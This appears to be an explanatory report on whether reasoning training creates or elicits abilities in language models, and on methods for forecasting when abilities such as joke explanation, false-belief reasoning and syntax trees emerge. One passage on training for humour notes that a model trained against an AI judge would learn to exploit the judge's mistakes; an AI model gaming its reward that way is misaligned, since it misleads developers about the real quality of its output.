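Developers also changed post-training, the training that follows pretraining, and several abilities appeared soon afterwards. The reasoning model o1-preview succeeded at drawing syntax trees and working out rules for speech sounds where GPT-4 had failed, and DeepSeek's R1 explained jokes somewhat better than V3, which had no comparable reasoning training. Post-training may have given these models new abilities, or it may have brought out (researchers say "elicited") abilities they already had but earlier tests hadn't shown.

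### Why intermediate steps help

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next token. Writing a chain of thought lets it do more, because each token it writes becomes part of its input and it can use the result of one calculation in the next.

A model that has to answer at once gets no chance to write down a wrong idea and reject it. A model that can reason first might guess that fricatives are always long in the invented language with the word "uvvilis". The short s at the end refutes this, so the model can try "long between vowels" instead and test that on the other words. With the weasel cartoon, it might start with the absurdity of animals campaigning, notice that this doesn't explain why the candidate calls himself a weasel, and look for another meaning.

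*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that writing out the reasoning helps most when a task takes several steps, the model is large, and larger models have so far scored little better than smaller ones. Later that year, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*. They collected 23 BIG-bench tests on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. Each prompt contained three examples, either with answers only or with the reasoning written out.

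With the reasoning, the average score of OpenAI's programming model Codex rose from 57 to 74 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the average rater. On a test about who is lying or telling the truth, Codex rose from 52 per cent, about chance, to 95. On several tests where larger models had done no better than smaller ones, the larger models now did much better.

Only the prompt had changed, so it brought out abilities the model already had. But it helped little with humour. On two of the tests, picking the funniest misspelling of a name and picking the sarcastic one of two statements, Codex did somewhat worse when it wrote out its reasoning.

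### How rewards produce a reasoning model

Reasoning training makes a model write useful steps without such examples. It relies on verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check cheaply. A common method works as follows:

1. The training program picks a problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests that the code must pass.
2. The model writes a group of solutions, perhaps eight, with some randomness so that they differ.
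3. A checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program calculates each solution's advantage, which is (reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely.

If two of the eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The checker grades only the answer. Habits such as rereading a step or trying another method become more common because the solutions that contain them are right more often.

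*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in the method. If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail all eight about 92 per cent of the time, so training teaches it least about the problems it is least able to solve.

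Progress has nevertheless been faster since reasoning models appeared. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Faster progress is compatible with either explanation, because bringing out abilities a model already has also raises its scores.

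### The dispute over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the training adds no new reasoning abilities. They compared models before and after it, but allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

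1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts will probably fail on a single try, but has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. The table shows how a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model performed on mathematics problems that were not in its reasoning training.

| Steps of reasoning training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
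|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the score for one attempt and slightly lowered the score for 256 attempts. To see how both can happen, suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of attempts. After training, it solves one in 80 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. Its average score for a single attempt rises from 5 to 40 per cent, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

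On 30 problems from a hard American school competition, the pretrained model solved 23 at least once. After reasoning training, it solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. They concluded that the pretrained model limits which problems can be solved, and that reasoning training makes it find its good solutions more often.

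With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by guessing. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The pretrained model had reasoned correctly at least once on five of the six hardest competition problems that they could judge. Guessing can't explain the programming result, because programs are very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

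The conclusion may not extend to larger training runs. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could give a model abilities it lacked at the start. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that it can. After a much longer run on more varied problems, their small model solved some tasks that the original failed on every attempt. Cai and colleagues also cite studies that found real improvement when a solution counts only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct.

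Their own experiment, from June 2026, addresses the blind spot directly. They gave each of five small models 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of what it could do. They then picked 20 problems around that limit, had a stronger model write worked solutions, fine-tuned the small model on these, and continued with ordinary reasoning training. After three rounds, the share of test problems that the models solved within 256 attempts had risen by 9.8 percentage points. Reasoning training without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

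Sixty worked solutions are far too few to cover the test problems, but they may have introduced methods that the small models would not have found. Yue and colleagues had found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, widens the range of problems the trained model can solve. So post-training can add abilities, at least when it uses solutions from outside the model. There is less evidence that rewards alone can add them, and it comes mainly from long training runs.

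Another approach is to try to match the results of reasoning training without doing any. *NeuReasoner* (2026) describes an elicitation method that let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model do as well in mathematics with its reasoning mode off as it did with the mode on. This is weaker evidence for elicitation than it seems. The model had already had reasoning training, so the experiment can't show what pretraining alone had given it.

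Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A student who gets a problem right once in 100 attempts, and can't tell which attempt was right, hasn't learned to solve it in any ordinary sense. Someone using a model usually sees only one answer. If having an ability means reliably solving a problem in one attempt, reasoning training can create an ability even if the model could already produce every correct solution occasionally, and a benchmark that allows one attempt will correctly show the ability as new.

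### Did older and smaller models only lack practice?

Ordinary fine-tuning raises a similar problem for claims of emergence. Newer models have often trained on material that resembles the tests, such as multiple-choice questions or worked mathematics problems. This differs from contamination because the test questions themselves need not be in the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt fine-tuned more than 50 models on the same task-related data before testing them on exam questions and school mathematics.

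Before the shared training, newer models clearly outperformed older ones that had used as much computation, but afterwards this advantage largely disappeared. The apparent jumps also shrank as the models received more of the shared training, because smaller models that had been near chance began to score above it. Du and colleagues' threshold on exam questions may therefore partly reflect when models learned to handle such questions.

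This shows that a jump between two models may come from a difference in how much they trained on similar tasks. It doesn't prove that the smaller models had the ability all along, because the shared training contained around 100,000 exam questions and several hundred thousand mathematics problems, which is enough to teach a good deal. Nobody has run the same experiment with joke explanations or syntax trees.

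How much post-training adds also depends on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of open models to estimate the best score that post-training can reach for a given amount of pretraining computation. Pretrained models were already close to that limit on a broad test of knowledge, but well below it on hard mathematics and on following instructions.

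The best scores on hard mathematics kept rising as methods improved, while the best scores on Suzgun's 23 tests hardly moved between mid-2024 and early 2025. However, most of these scores came from a public leaderboard that did not let models write a chain of thought on the 23 tests, so it would have missed much of the benefit of reasoning training.

### Humour beside arithmetic

By 2025 the leading models had nearly perfect scores on many of those tests. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), by Mehran Kazemi and colleagues, replaced each one with a harder test of the same kind of skill. Instead of judging misspelled names, a model has to pick the readers' favourite among captions from the *New Yorker* contest. In another test it has to identify which of three online comments are sarcastic, and a third uses Linguistics Olympiad puzzles. The rest cover skills such as counting, arithmetic and logic.

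The best ordinary model scored 9.8 per cent overall, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored 44.8. These figures are harmonic means, so a single very low score pulls them down sharply. A model with 60 per cent on one test and 2 per cent on another would have a simple average of 31 but a harmonic mean of about 4. The gap between the two models partly reflects how few tests o3-mini failed completely.

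Reasoning models gained most on counting, arithmetic, planning and following algorithms, and little or nothing on humour, sarcasm, common sense and judgements about causes. The caption test measures whether a model shares readers' taste, so the humour result doesn't necessarily conflict with R1's better explanations of jokes. On the caption test, o3 was also no better than its predecessors.

The sarcasm result may also reflect missing information more than weak reasoning. The comments come from Reddit, where their writers had marked them as sarcastic, and without the mark even a person may not be able to tell. On another sarcasm test, in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised 96 per cent of the sarcastic posts and Gemini 2.0 Flash all of them, though neither is a reasoning model.

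Overall scores on BIG-Bench Extra Hard have since risen a great deal. o3-mini's ordinary average was 54.2 per cent. According to *Gemma 4 31B*, which describes Google DeepMind's open reasoning models, the 31-billion-parameter version scores 74.4 per cent and the 12-billion-parameter version 53.0. Their predecessor Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters and no reasoning, scored 19.3.

These totals don't show whether models got better at humour. Captions, sarcasm and linguistic puzzles make up only about 13 per cent of the questions, so a model could score 74 per cent without getting any of those right.

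Training on one kind of checkable task can help with others, but the effect may be small. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that training on automatically generated puzzles raised a small model's score on the benchmark from about 11 to 14 per cent. The model did significantly better on six of the 23 tests and worse on one.

Reasoning can even make a model less accurate. When Larni and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model letter tasks with one worked example, it scored 90 per cent without reasoning and 82 per cent with it. They suspect that when a model can already do the task, a chain of thought mainly introduces inconsistencies.

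### Which arrivals were new?

The best case that training created a new ability comes from predicting which captions readers will like. Training on readers' votes gave GPT-4o information that it had lacked and that no prompt could have brought out.

Reasoning training seems to have improved explanations of jokes more by bringing out an existing ability than by creating a new one, because R1-Zero's reasoning training included no jokes and V3 already did fairly well on HumorBench without such training. The training may still have improved a general skill of combining facts, which would be new in a weaker sense.

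Reasoning training can't explain why GPT-4 passed false-belief tests in 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released o1-preview. OLMo 2 models could correctly complete many false-belief stories before fine-tuning, which suggests that pretraining supplied much of what was needed. But OpenAI never released the base version of GPT-4, so outsiders can't tell how much fine-tuning added.

o1's syntax trees and sound rules could be either. GPT-4 drew some trees correctly, as it would if the ability was present but unreliable. It hardly ever found where a sound changes, and nobody has checked whether it would have done so in 256 attempts. OpenAI has not released the model that it trained to produce o1, so outsiders can't repeat Yue's comparison with it.

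Researchers could run the comparison on DeepSeek's models, since R1-Zero and the pretrained model behind it are both public. They would need tasks that are hard to get right by guessing. A sound change has a limited number of plausible positions, and if there were 20, a model that picked one at random each time would almost certainly hit the right one within 256 attempts. A false-belief question with two possible answers is even easier to guess, since ten attempts would nearly always include the right one. Syntax trees would work better, because few wrong methods produce a complete and correct tree.

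### Why taste is hard to train

No program can check whether a joke is funny the way one can quickly check a sum, and having people rate jokes instead would be slow and expensive. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small models for 230 steps with 1,024 answers at each step, or about 235,000 answers in total. If each answer were a joke rated by ten people, the run would need more than two million ratings. The ratings would also conflict, since even experts often disagree about which caption is funnier.

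Deshpande and colleagues avoided human judges by using a word game, Codenames, in which creative answers have checkable results. A player gives a one-word clue that links several target words without suggesting the other words on the board. "Platform", for example, could link "chair", "altar" and "stage". Another model then guesses which words the clue refers to, and the reward is

share of target words guessed − share of other words guessed − share of guesses that are not on the board.

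In the training game, a clue earns a reward of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 if the guesser finds three of four targets and also picks one of four other words. After training, a model with eight billion parameters did modestly better on eight of ten creativity tests and slightly worse on reasoning. Models with 1.7 billion and four billion parameters became better at reasoning and less creative. The game rewards an unexpected link that someone else can follow, which is part of what a joke needs, but a clue can earn the full reward without being funny.

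The lack of an exact check doesn't make training impossible. Before reasoning models, developers were already training chatbots to be helpful and polite, which no program can check either. They collected people's choices between pairs of answers and trained a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score. The scores have to fit the choices according to

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

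If answer A leads by one point, people should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. The reward model can then score millions of new answers without asking anyone. Deshpande and colleagues cite a 2025 method that uses people's judgements of creativity in a similar way to train for novelty, diversity and surprise.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on readers' votes, and the result could serve as a reward model for jokes. But it was much less accurate at comparing two fairly good captions. As the model being trained improved, more of the comparisons would be between fairly good jokes, which take finer judgment, and the rewards would become less reliable.

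A model trained to write captions would also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo judged Claude's captions far more favourably than the former *New Yorker* editor did, so using it as the judge in training could easily reward the wordiness that the editor complained about. Developers could limit this by collecting new votes on the model's own jokes as it learned. The contest's existing ratings can't replace these votes because they are for captions that people wrote.

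## Could anyone have predicted when they would arrive?

Neither sceptics nor enthusiasts seem to have published a dated forecast of when a language model would explain a joke, track a false belief or draw a syntax tree. People did make predictions about a related skill, working out what a pronoun refers to, but those predictions were wrong. Developers could accurately forecast a model's loss before they had finished training it, but most methods for forecasting particular abilities came after these three had arrived, and none would have predicted when all three would arrive.

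### What people expected

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense inspired by a sentence of Terry Winograd's. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to, and comes from a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Guessing gives a score of 50 per cent, and people score about 95.

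Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that the task seemed far beyond the technology of the time. Results supported this view for most of a decade. The 2018 score below comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

| Date | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 pronouns, in the only contest | 58% |
| 2018 | The original 285 | 57.1% |
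| May 2019 | 273 of the originals | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | The same 273 | 90.1% |

The 2016 questions were different, so the first two rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who extended the trend at the end of 2018 would have forecast no progress. A year later, language models fine-tuned on similar questions scored close to human level.

The creators of the test were more wrong about what a pass would mean, because they expected a system that could answer such questions to have broad common sense. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of them that people would find clever techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Two months later Ed Hovy, a researcher in language processing, remarked that a smart graduate student could probably crack the test. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5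 per cent. The critics gave no dates either, but Kocijan and colleagues now side with them about what a pass means, partly because later work found that scores dropped significantly under stricter conditions.

Claims about theory of mind and linguistic reasoning were mostly about what models could do at the time, and some were too pessimistic while others were too optimistic. Sap and colleagues concluded in October 2022 that theory of mind does not emerge automatically in large models, eight months before GPT-4 passed Kosinski's strict test. They may still be right about "automatically", because GPT-4 had also had post-training. Chomsky and his co-authors dismissed learning from big data about 18 months before o1-preview drew its syntax trees. Among the optimistic claims, Kosinski's early result for davinci-003 did not hold once proper controls were added, and Beguš and colleagues later withdrew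 some of the credit they had given GPT-4.

Surveys of AI researchers contain forecasts with dates. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, and collected about 250 estimates per task. The tasks included coding a whole payment website, writing songs that could pass for Taylor Swift's, and folding laundry. According to the combined estimates, 35 of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

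These forecasts are hard to evaluate. If each of the 35 tasks had exactly an even chance of being feasible by the end of 2033, we would expect 17 or 18 to be feasible by then, and the rest could miss the date without showing that the forecasts were wrong. A task also counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to, so a task that nobody has done may still count. GPT-4 had already passed the false-belief tests by the time the survey came out.

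### Why loss is easier to forecast than a test score

To forecast loss, developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results and extend it. OpenAI used this one, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023):

loss = a × C^b + c.

C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. Suppose c is 1.7, and the rest of the loss is 1.6 at 10¹⁸ operations and 0.8 at 10²⁰. If the rest keeps halving with every hundredfold increase in computation, it will be 0.2 at 10²⁴, for a total loss of 1.9.

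OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after the main run began, it forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, and the actual loss was very close to the forecast.

Predicting a larger model's results from smaller ones can require testing many training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. The researchers found no usable curve when they tried only four or 16 combinations of settings per size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

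Individual abilities are harder to forecast than loss, and people knew this before the three abilities arrived. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compared predicting loss to predicting a season's average weather, and predicting the score on one task to the harder problem of predicting the weather on a particular day. For example, on the benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than six billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, where guessing gives 25. The version with 280 billion scored 60.

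Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that an ability may go unnoticed until somebody tries the right prompt. Their paper appeared in February 2022, two months before Google published PaLM's explanations of jokes.

OpenAI did manage to forecast one kind of test score. It asked models to write short programs and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that worked. For a single problem, the relationship is roughly

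−log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k),

where α and k are positive constants, and OpenAI averaged the left-hand side over many problems. If the left-hand side halves with every tenfold increase in computation, a model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts will be followed by models that solve it in 10, 32, 56 and 75 per cent. A test that allows one attempt would show a jump somewhere in the middle, although the formula is smooth throughout.

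OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to forecast GPT-4's results on groups of problems sorted by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and used only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, so it was forecasting how an ability would become reliable after it had first appeared.

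Results on another test, "hindsight neglect", went in the opposite direction from the one a trend line would have predicted. The task is to judge whether a bet was worth taking. If a man has a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $5, the bet is a bad one even if he happens to win. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that the worked examples in the prompt are misleading, because in them every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model can therefore learn to judge bets by their results.

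Larger models had been doing worse on this test, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did much better. The test is somewhat like a false-belief story, because the right answer depends on what the man could know when he chose, not on what happened afterwards.

### The trouble with wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests pose a separate difficulty for prediction. Schaeffer had earlier argued that scoring rules create many apparent jumps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked individual questions across five families of models.

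The probability that a model gives to the right answer is fairly predictable. On a set of hard school science questions, it rose closely with computation (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 per cent of the questions. But a model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the other options. When the researchers divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, only about 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered the figure further.

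A multiple-choice score depends on how probability is divided among the wrong answers, as well as on how much the right one gets. A model that gives the right answer 40 per cent is marked correct if three wrong answers get 20 each, but marked wrong if a single one gets 60. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability of the wrong options could vary by orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right one. Averaging over many questions does not cancel this out, because each result depends on whether one particular wrong answer overtakes the right one. The Brier score, which Schaeffer had used to smooth out jumps, doesn't solve the problem either.

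False-belief stories are a good example because they contain a tempting wrong answer, the place where the object really is. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' stories about actions, OLMo 2's false-belief score fell from the smallest model to the next size up before it rose. A forecaster who had seen only those two models would have concluded that the ability was disappearing.

### Bringing the jump forward

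Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, set out to forecast an ability from models that do not yet show it. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes its score leave the level of guessing earlier, at a higher pretraining loss, and more examples move this point further. The method uses that shift:

1. Take copies of a small model, saved at several points in its training.
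2. Fine-tune each copy on different numbers of examples of the task.
3. For each number of examples, find the loss at which scores start to rise.
4. Extend the pattern back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

The curve for the last step is

loss at which scores start to rise = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are constants to fit. The researchers used copies of a model with three billion parameters that scored at or near the level of guessing, and forecast when models with seven and 13 billion would start to improve. They then left out the more capable copies to see how early the forecast would still work.

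| Test | Extra computation that the forecast could cover |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

The grammar test is the closest to metalinguistic ability, and it had one of the shorter leads. Even a fourfold lead in computation would have been too short for the original GPT-3 models, because the largest took about 13 times as much computation as the next largest. It had about 13 times as many parameters and trained on the same amount of text.

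The forecasts are also less exact than they look. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, but a difference of 0.1 can correspond to a much larger model. In a separate forecast about difficult programming problems, they estimated that Llama 2 would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, where its loss would be 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. Nobody can check that forecast, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 of that size.

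### Comparing many models at once

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined 77 pretrained models from 21 families to fill the gaps between the model sizes in any one family. They found that three numbers per model accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in scores on a set of standard benchmarks. One number, which reflected general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent by itself. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

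Calling these numbers S₁, S₂ and S₃, they forecast the score on a new task with

log(score / (1 − score)) ≈ a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃.

Within one family of models, the three numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of computation. If the left-hand side of the formula goes up by two with each tenfold increase in computation, a score of 2 per cent will be followed by scores of 12, 50 and 88 per cent. So this formula can also produce a rise that looks sudden from steady progress.

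The researchers tested the method on four tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Using only weaker models, many of which scored barely above guessing, they forecast fairly accurately where stronger models would start to improve sharply. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up, which is better evidence than most work in this field offers.

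But Ruan and colleagues had chosen tasks on which some models had already succeeded. If every available model still scores at chance, there is no trend to fit. They also assume that a new task depends on the same few abilities as the standard benchmarks. This is plausible for arithmetic but less so for jokes, since o3 scored highest on HumorBench but was no better than older models at predicting which captions readers prefer.

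In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) deal with the lack of early successes differently. They take a solution written by an expert or a stronger model and measure how well the model being tested predicts each token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step after reading the earlier ones. They calculate 80 such measures, some of which give more weight to rare words or to places where the model is uncertain.

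They combined these measures to predict the ranking of 18 reasoning models on difficult tests. The predicted order had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual order, compared with 0.36 for predictions from loss on ordinary web text. They also used early copies of a seven-billion-parameter model to forecast its scores after about 18 times as much training. These forecasts missed by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for those from computation.

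Two of the ten tests in that experiment are close to this report's subject. On Winogrande, a large collection of Winograd-style sentences, the new method's predictions were off by 1.0 point and those based on loss by 7.8. On SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions, the errors were 1.6 points for the new method and 1.1 for loss. The best measure varied from task to task, and Patel and colleagues have not tried the method on open-ended writing.

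None of these methods accounts for new ways of training. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that post-training can reach for a given amount of computation, then tested how long such estimates hold. They fitted a curve that 98 per cent of models should fall below and compared it with models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98 per cent, but hard mathematics was again an exception. The researchers compared only models within the range of computation they had already seen, so the four successes show that the limits were stable for a while, but not that the curve can predict the scores of larger models.

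### A warning inside the network

All these forecasts use scores or probabilities. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead looked for an earlier change inside the network. The paper used the formation of a previous-token head as a warning sign that the network would learn to continue a repeated pattern. That ability depends on an induction head, which forms after the previous-token head.

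Howe trained 30 tiny networks that differed only in their random start. The networks acquired the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the previous-token head typically gave 975 steps' warning, or about 15 per cent of the run. The earlier this head formed, the earlier the network tended to acquire the ability (correlation 0.977). A rule based on loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, when the change had already begun. Tracking the head produces a separate forecast for each network, so it accounts for some of the chance variation in timing.

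Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new networks. The ability arrived within the rule's 300-step window in all ten networks of a wider design and in nine of ten that learned a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the warning time. A proportional rule worked better, with the ability arriving at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning appeared.

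The warning sign also gave false alarms in one setting. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful in itself, and prevented ten networks from ever learning to continue patterns. The previous-token head still formed in all ten. The false alarms all disappeared when Howe also required a slight improvement in the networks' behaviour before counting a warning.

These results cover a single ability in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages, and researchers already knew which head to watch. Howe does not claim that the method works for the largest models. The heads that Sahin and colleagues found might be an early sign that a model will learn to reason about false beliefs, but they could cause false alarms if they form because they are useful for computer code, long before a model can follow a story.

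### Could any method have dated the three abilities?

Every method that starts from scores, loss or computation also needs a guess about when a company will release a model of the required size. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and computation secret, so an outsider with a perfect formula could still have missed the date, though the company itself was much better placed to predict it.

The ability to reason about false beliefs was probably the most predictable of the three. Kosinski's tasks have definite answers, and models released in January and November 2022 solved 5 and 20 per cent of them. If mistakes were independent, those models got about 83 and 90 per cent of single sentences right. Someone who had the full set of tasks in November 2022, and assumed that the error rate per sentence would keep falling at that pace, would have forecast that about 35 per cent of tasks would be solved by June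 2023. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, which the same trend would have reached only in the spring of 2025.

This crude forecast from two data points gives a date almost two years too late. OpenAI could have done better by applying its pass-rate method to single sentences in smaller models trained like GPT-4. It would have needed to forecast results on true-belief and false-belief stories separately, so that a bias towards one kind did not look like progress. Snell's method could also have helped, since false-belief stories are easy to produce in the hundreds, but it was published more than a year after GPT-4 passed.

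For syntax trees and sound rules, extending a trend in model size would not have predicted the main improvement, which came with o1-preview after a change in training. There were two earlier hints. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues showed that weak models could be used to forecast how much stronger ones would gain from a chain of thought in school mathematics, and GPT-4 occasionally produced correct trees. But an outsider could not have known from either hint that a reasoning model was four months away.

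It was hardest to predict when models would be able to explain jokes, mainly because nobody had a suitable series of scores. PaLM's explanations in 2022 were a few chosen examples, and HumorBench appeared only in 2025, after the best models had become good at the task. The method of Patel and colleagues might have worked earlier, because it needs only explanations that people have written. Researchers could have given successive models a human explanation of the weasel caption, cut off just before it stated the word's second meaning, and measured the probability each model assigned to that meaning. Such a test would have shown progress before any model could explain the joke by itself, though researchers would still have had to decide how good an explanation must be before the ability counts as having arrived.

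## Which human skills will AI match next?

Nobody seems to have predicted correctly when language models would acquire humour, theory of mind and linguistic reasoning, and there is even less evidence for dating skills that models still lack. Predicting the order in which skills will arrive may be easier. The explanations for the earlier delays suggest five questions to ask about a skill. Mathematics, forecasting and freelance work, where models had all improved quickly by late 2026, provide a rough test of those questions.

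### Five indicators

| Question about a skill | Why it should matter | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone check the answers cheaply? | Reasoning training needs a reward for every attempt | Skills that only people can judge improve just as fast |
| Have people recorded many examples? | GPT-4o needed readers' votes to predict their taste in captions | A skill arrives with hardly any examples, or fails to arrive despite millions |
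| Are most of the component skills already there? | If success rates multiply, fixing the last weak part has a large effect | Models pass a test of every part and still fail at the whole |
| How long does the task run? | Every further step is another chance to go wrong | Models do long tasks as reliably as short ones of the same kind |
| Does success depend on one audience's taste? | Audiences disagree, and training on one group's votes teaches only that group's taste | A model pleases a particular audience without having seen its judgements |

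The indicators overlap. A skill that depends on taste is usually also hard to check, so these two indicators are not independent evidence that AI will match it late. The question about component skills is the hardest to answer in advance, because nobody has a complete list of the skills needed to explain a joke, let alone run a project. The indicators also come from looking back at three abilities, so they would fit those abilities even if they could not predict any others.

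### Three skills that moved quickly

Mathematics fits the indicators best. A proof written for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, either passes or fails, and published mathematics contains plenty of examples. Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, with a version for Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and was also made with AI.

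Most attempts failed, however. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, counts solutions or progress on 372 problems, or about 9 per cent. Such a low success rate is still useful in mathematics because a reliable check lets mathematicians discard the failures. If a novelist's assistant succeeded as rarely, someone would have to read through the failures to find the successes.

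Part of mathematics has no such check. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners accept that AI can now solve major problems but object that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. By the indicators, AI should match humans at proving a given statement before it matches them at choosing worthwhile problems and finding proofs that teach people something.

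Forecasting questions also have right answers, though it may take months to learn them. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest between professional forecasters and AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of the bots' team against the professionals' for each season, where zero would mean that they did equally well:

| Season | Bots' score per question |
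|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, so the contest is a statistical tie, though the two teams may not be equally good. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

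Nearly all the indicators favour forecasting, since questions are short, news archives are large and the answers don't depend on taste. But the indicators would not have helped predict when AI would match human forecasters. Anyone who extrapolated from the scores in mid-2025 would have expected the bots to fall further behind. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that year that the best models could not compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged that they were close.

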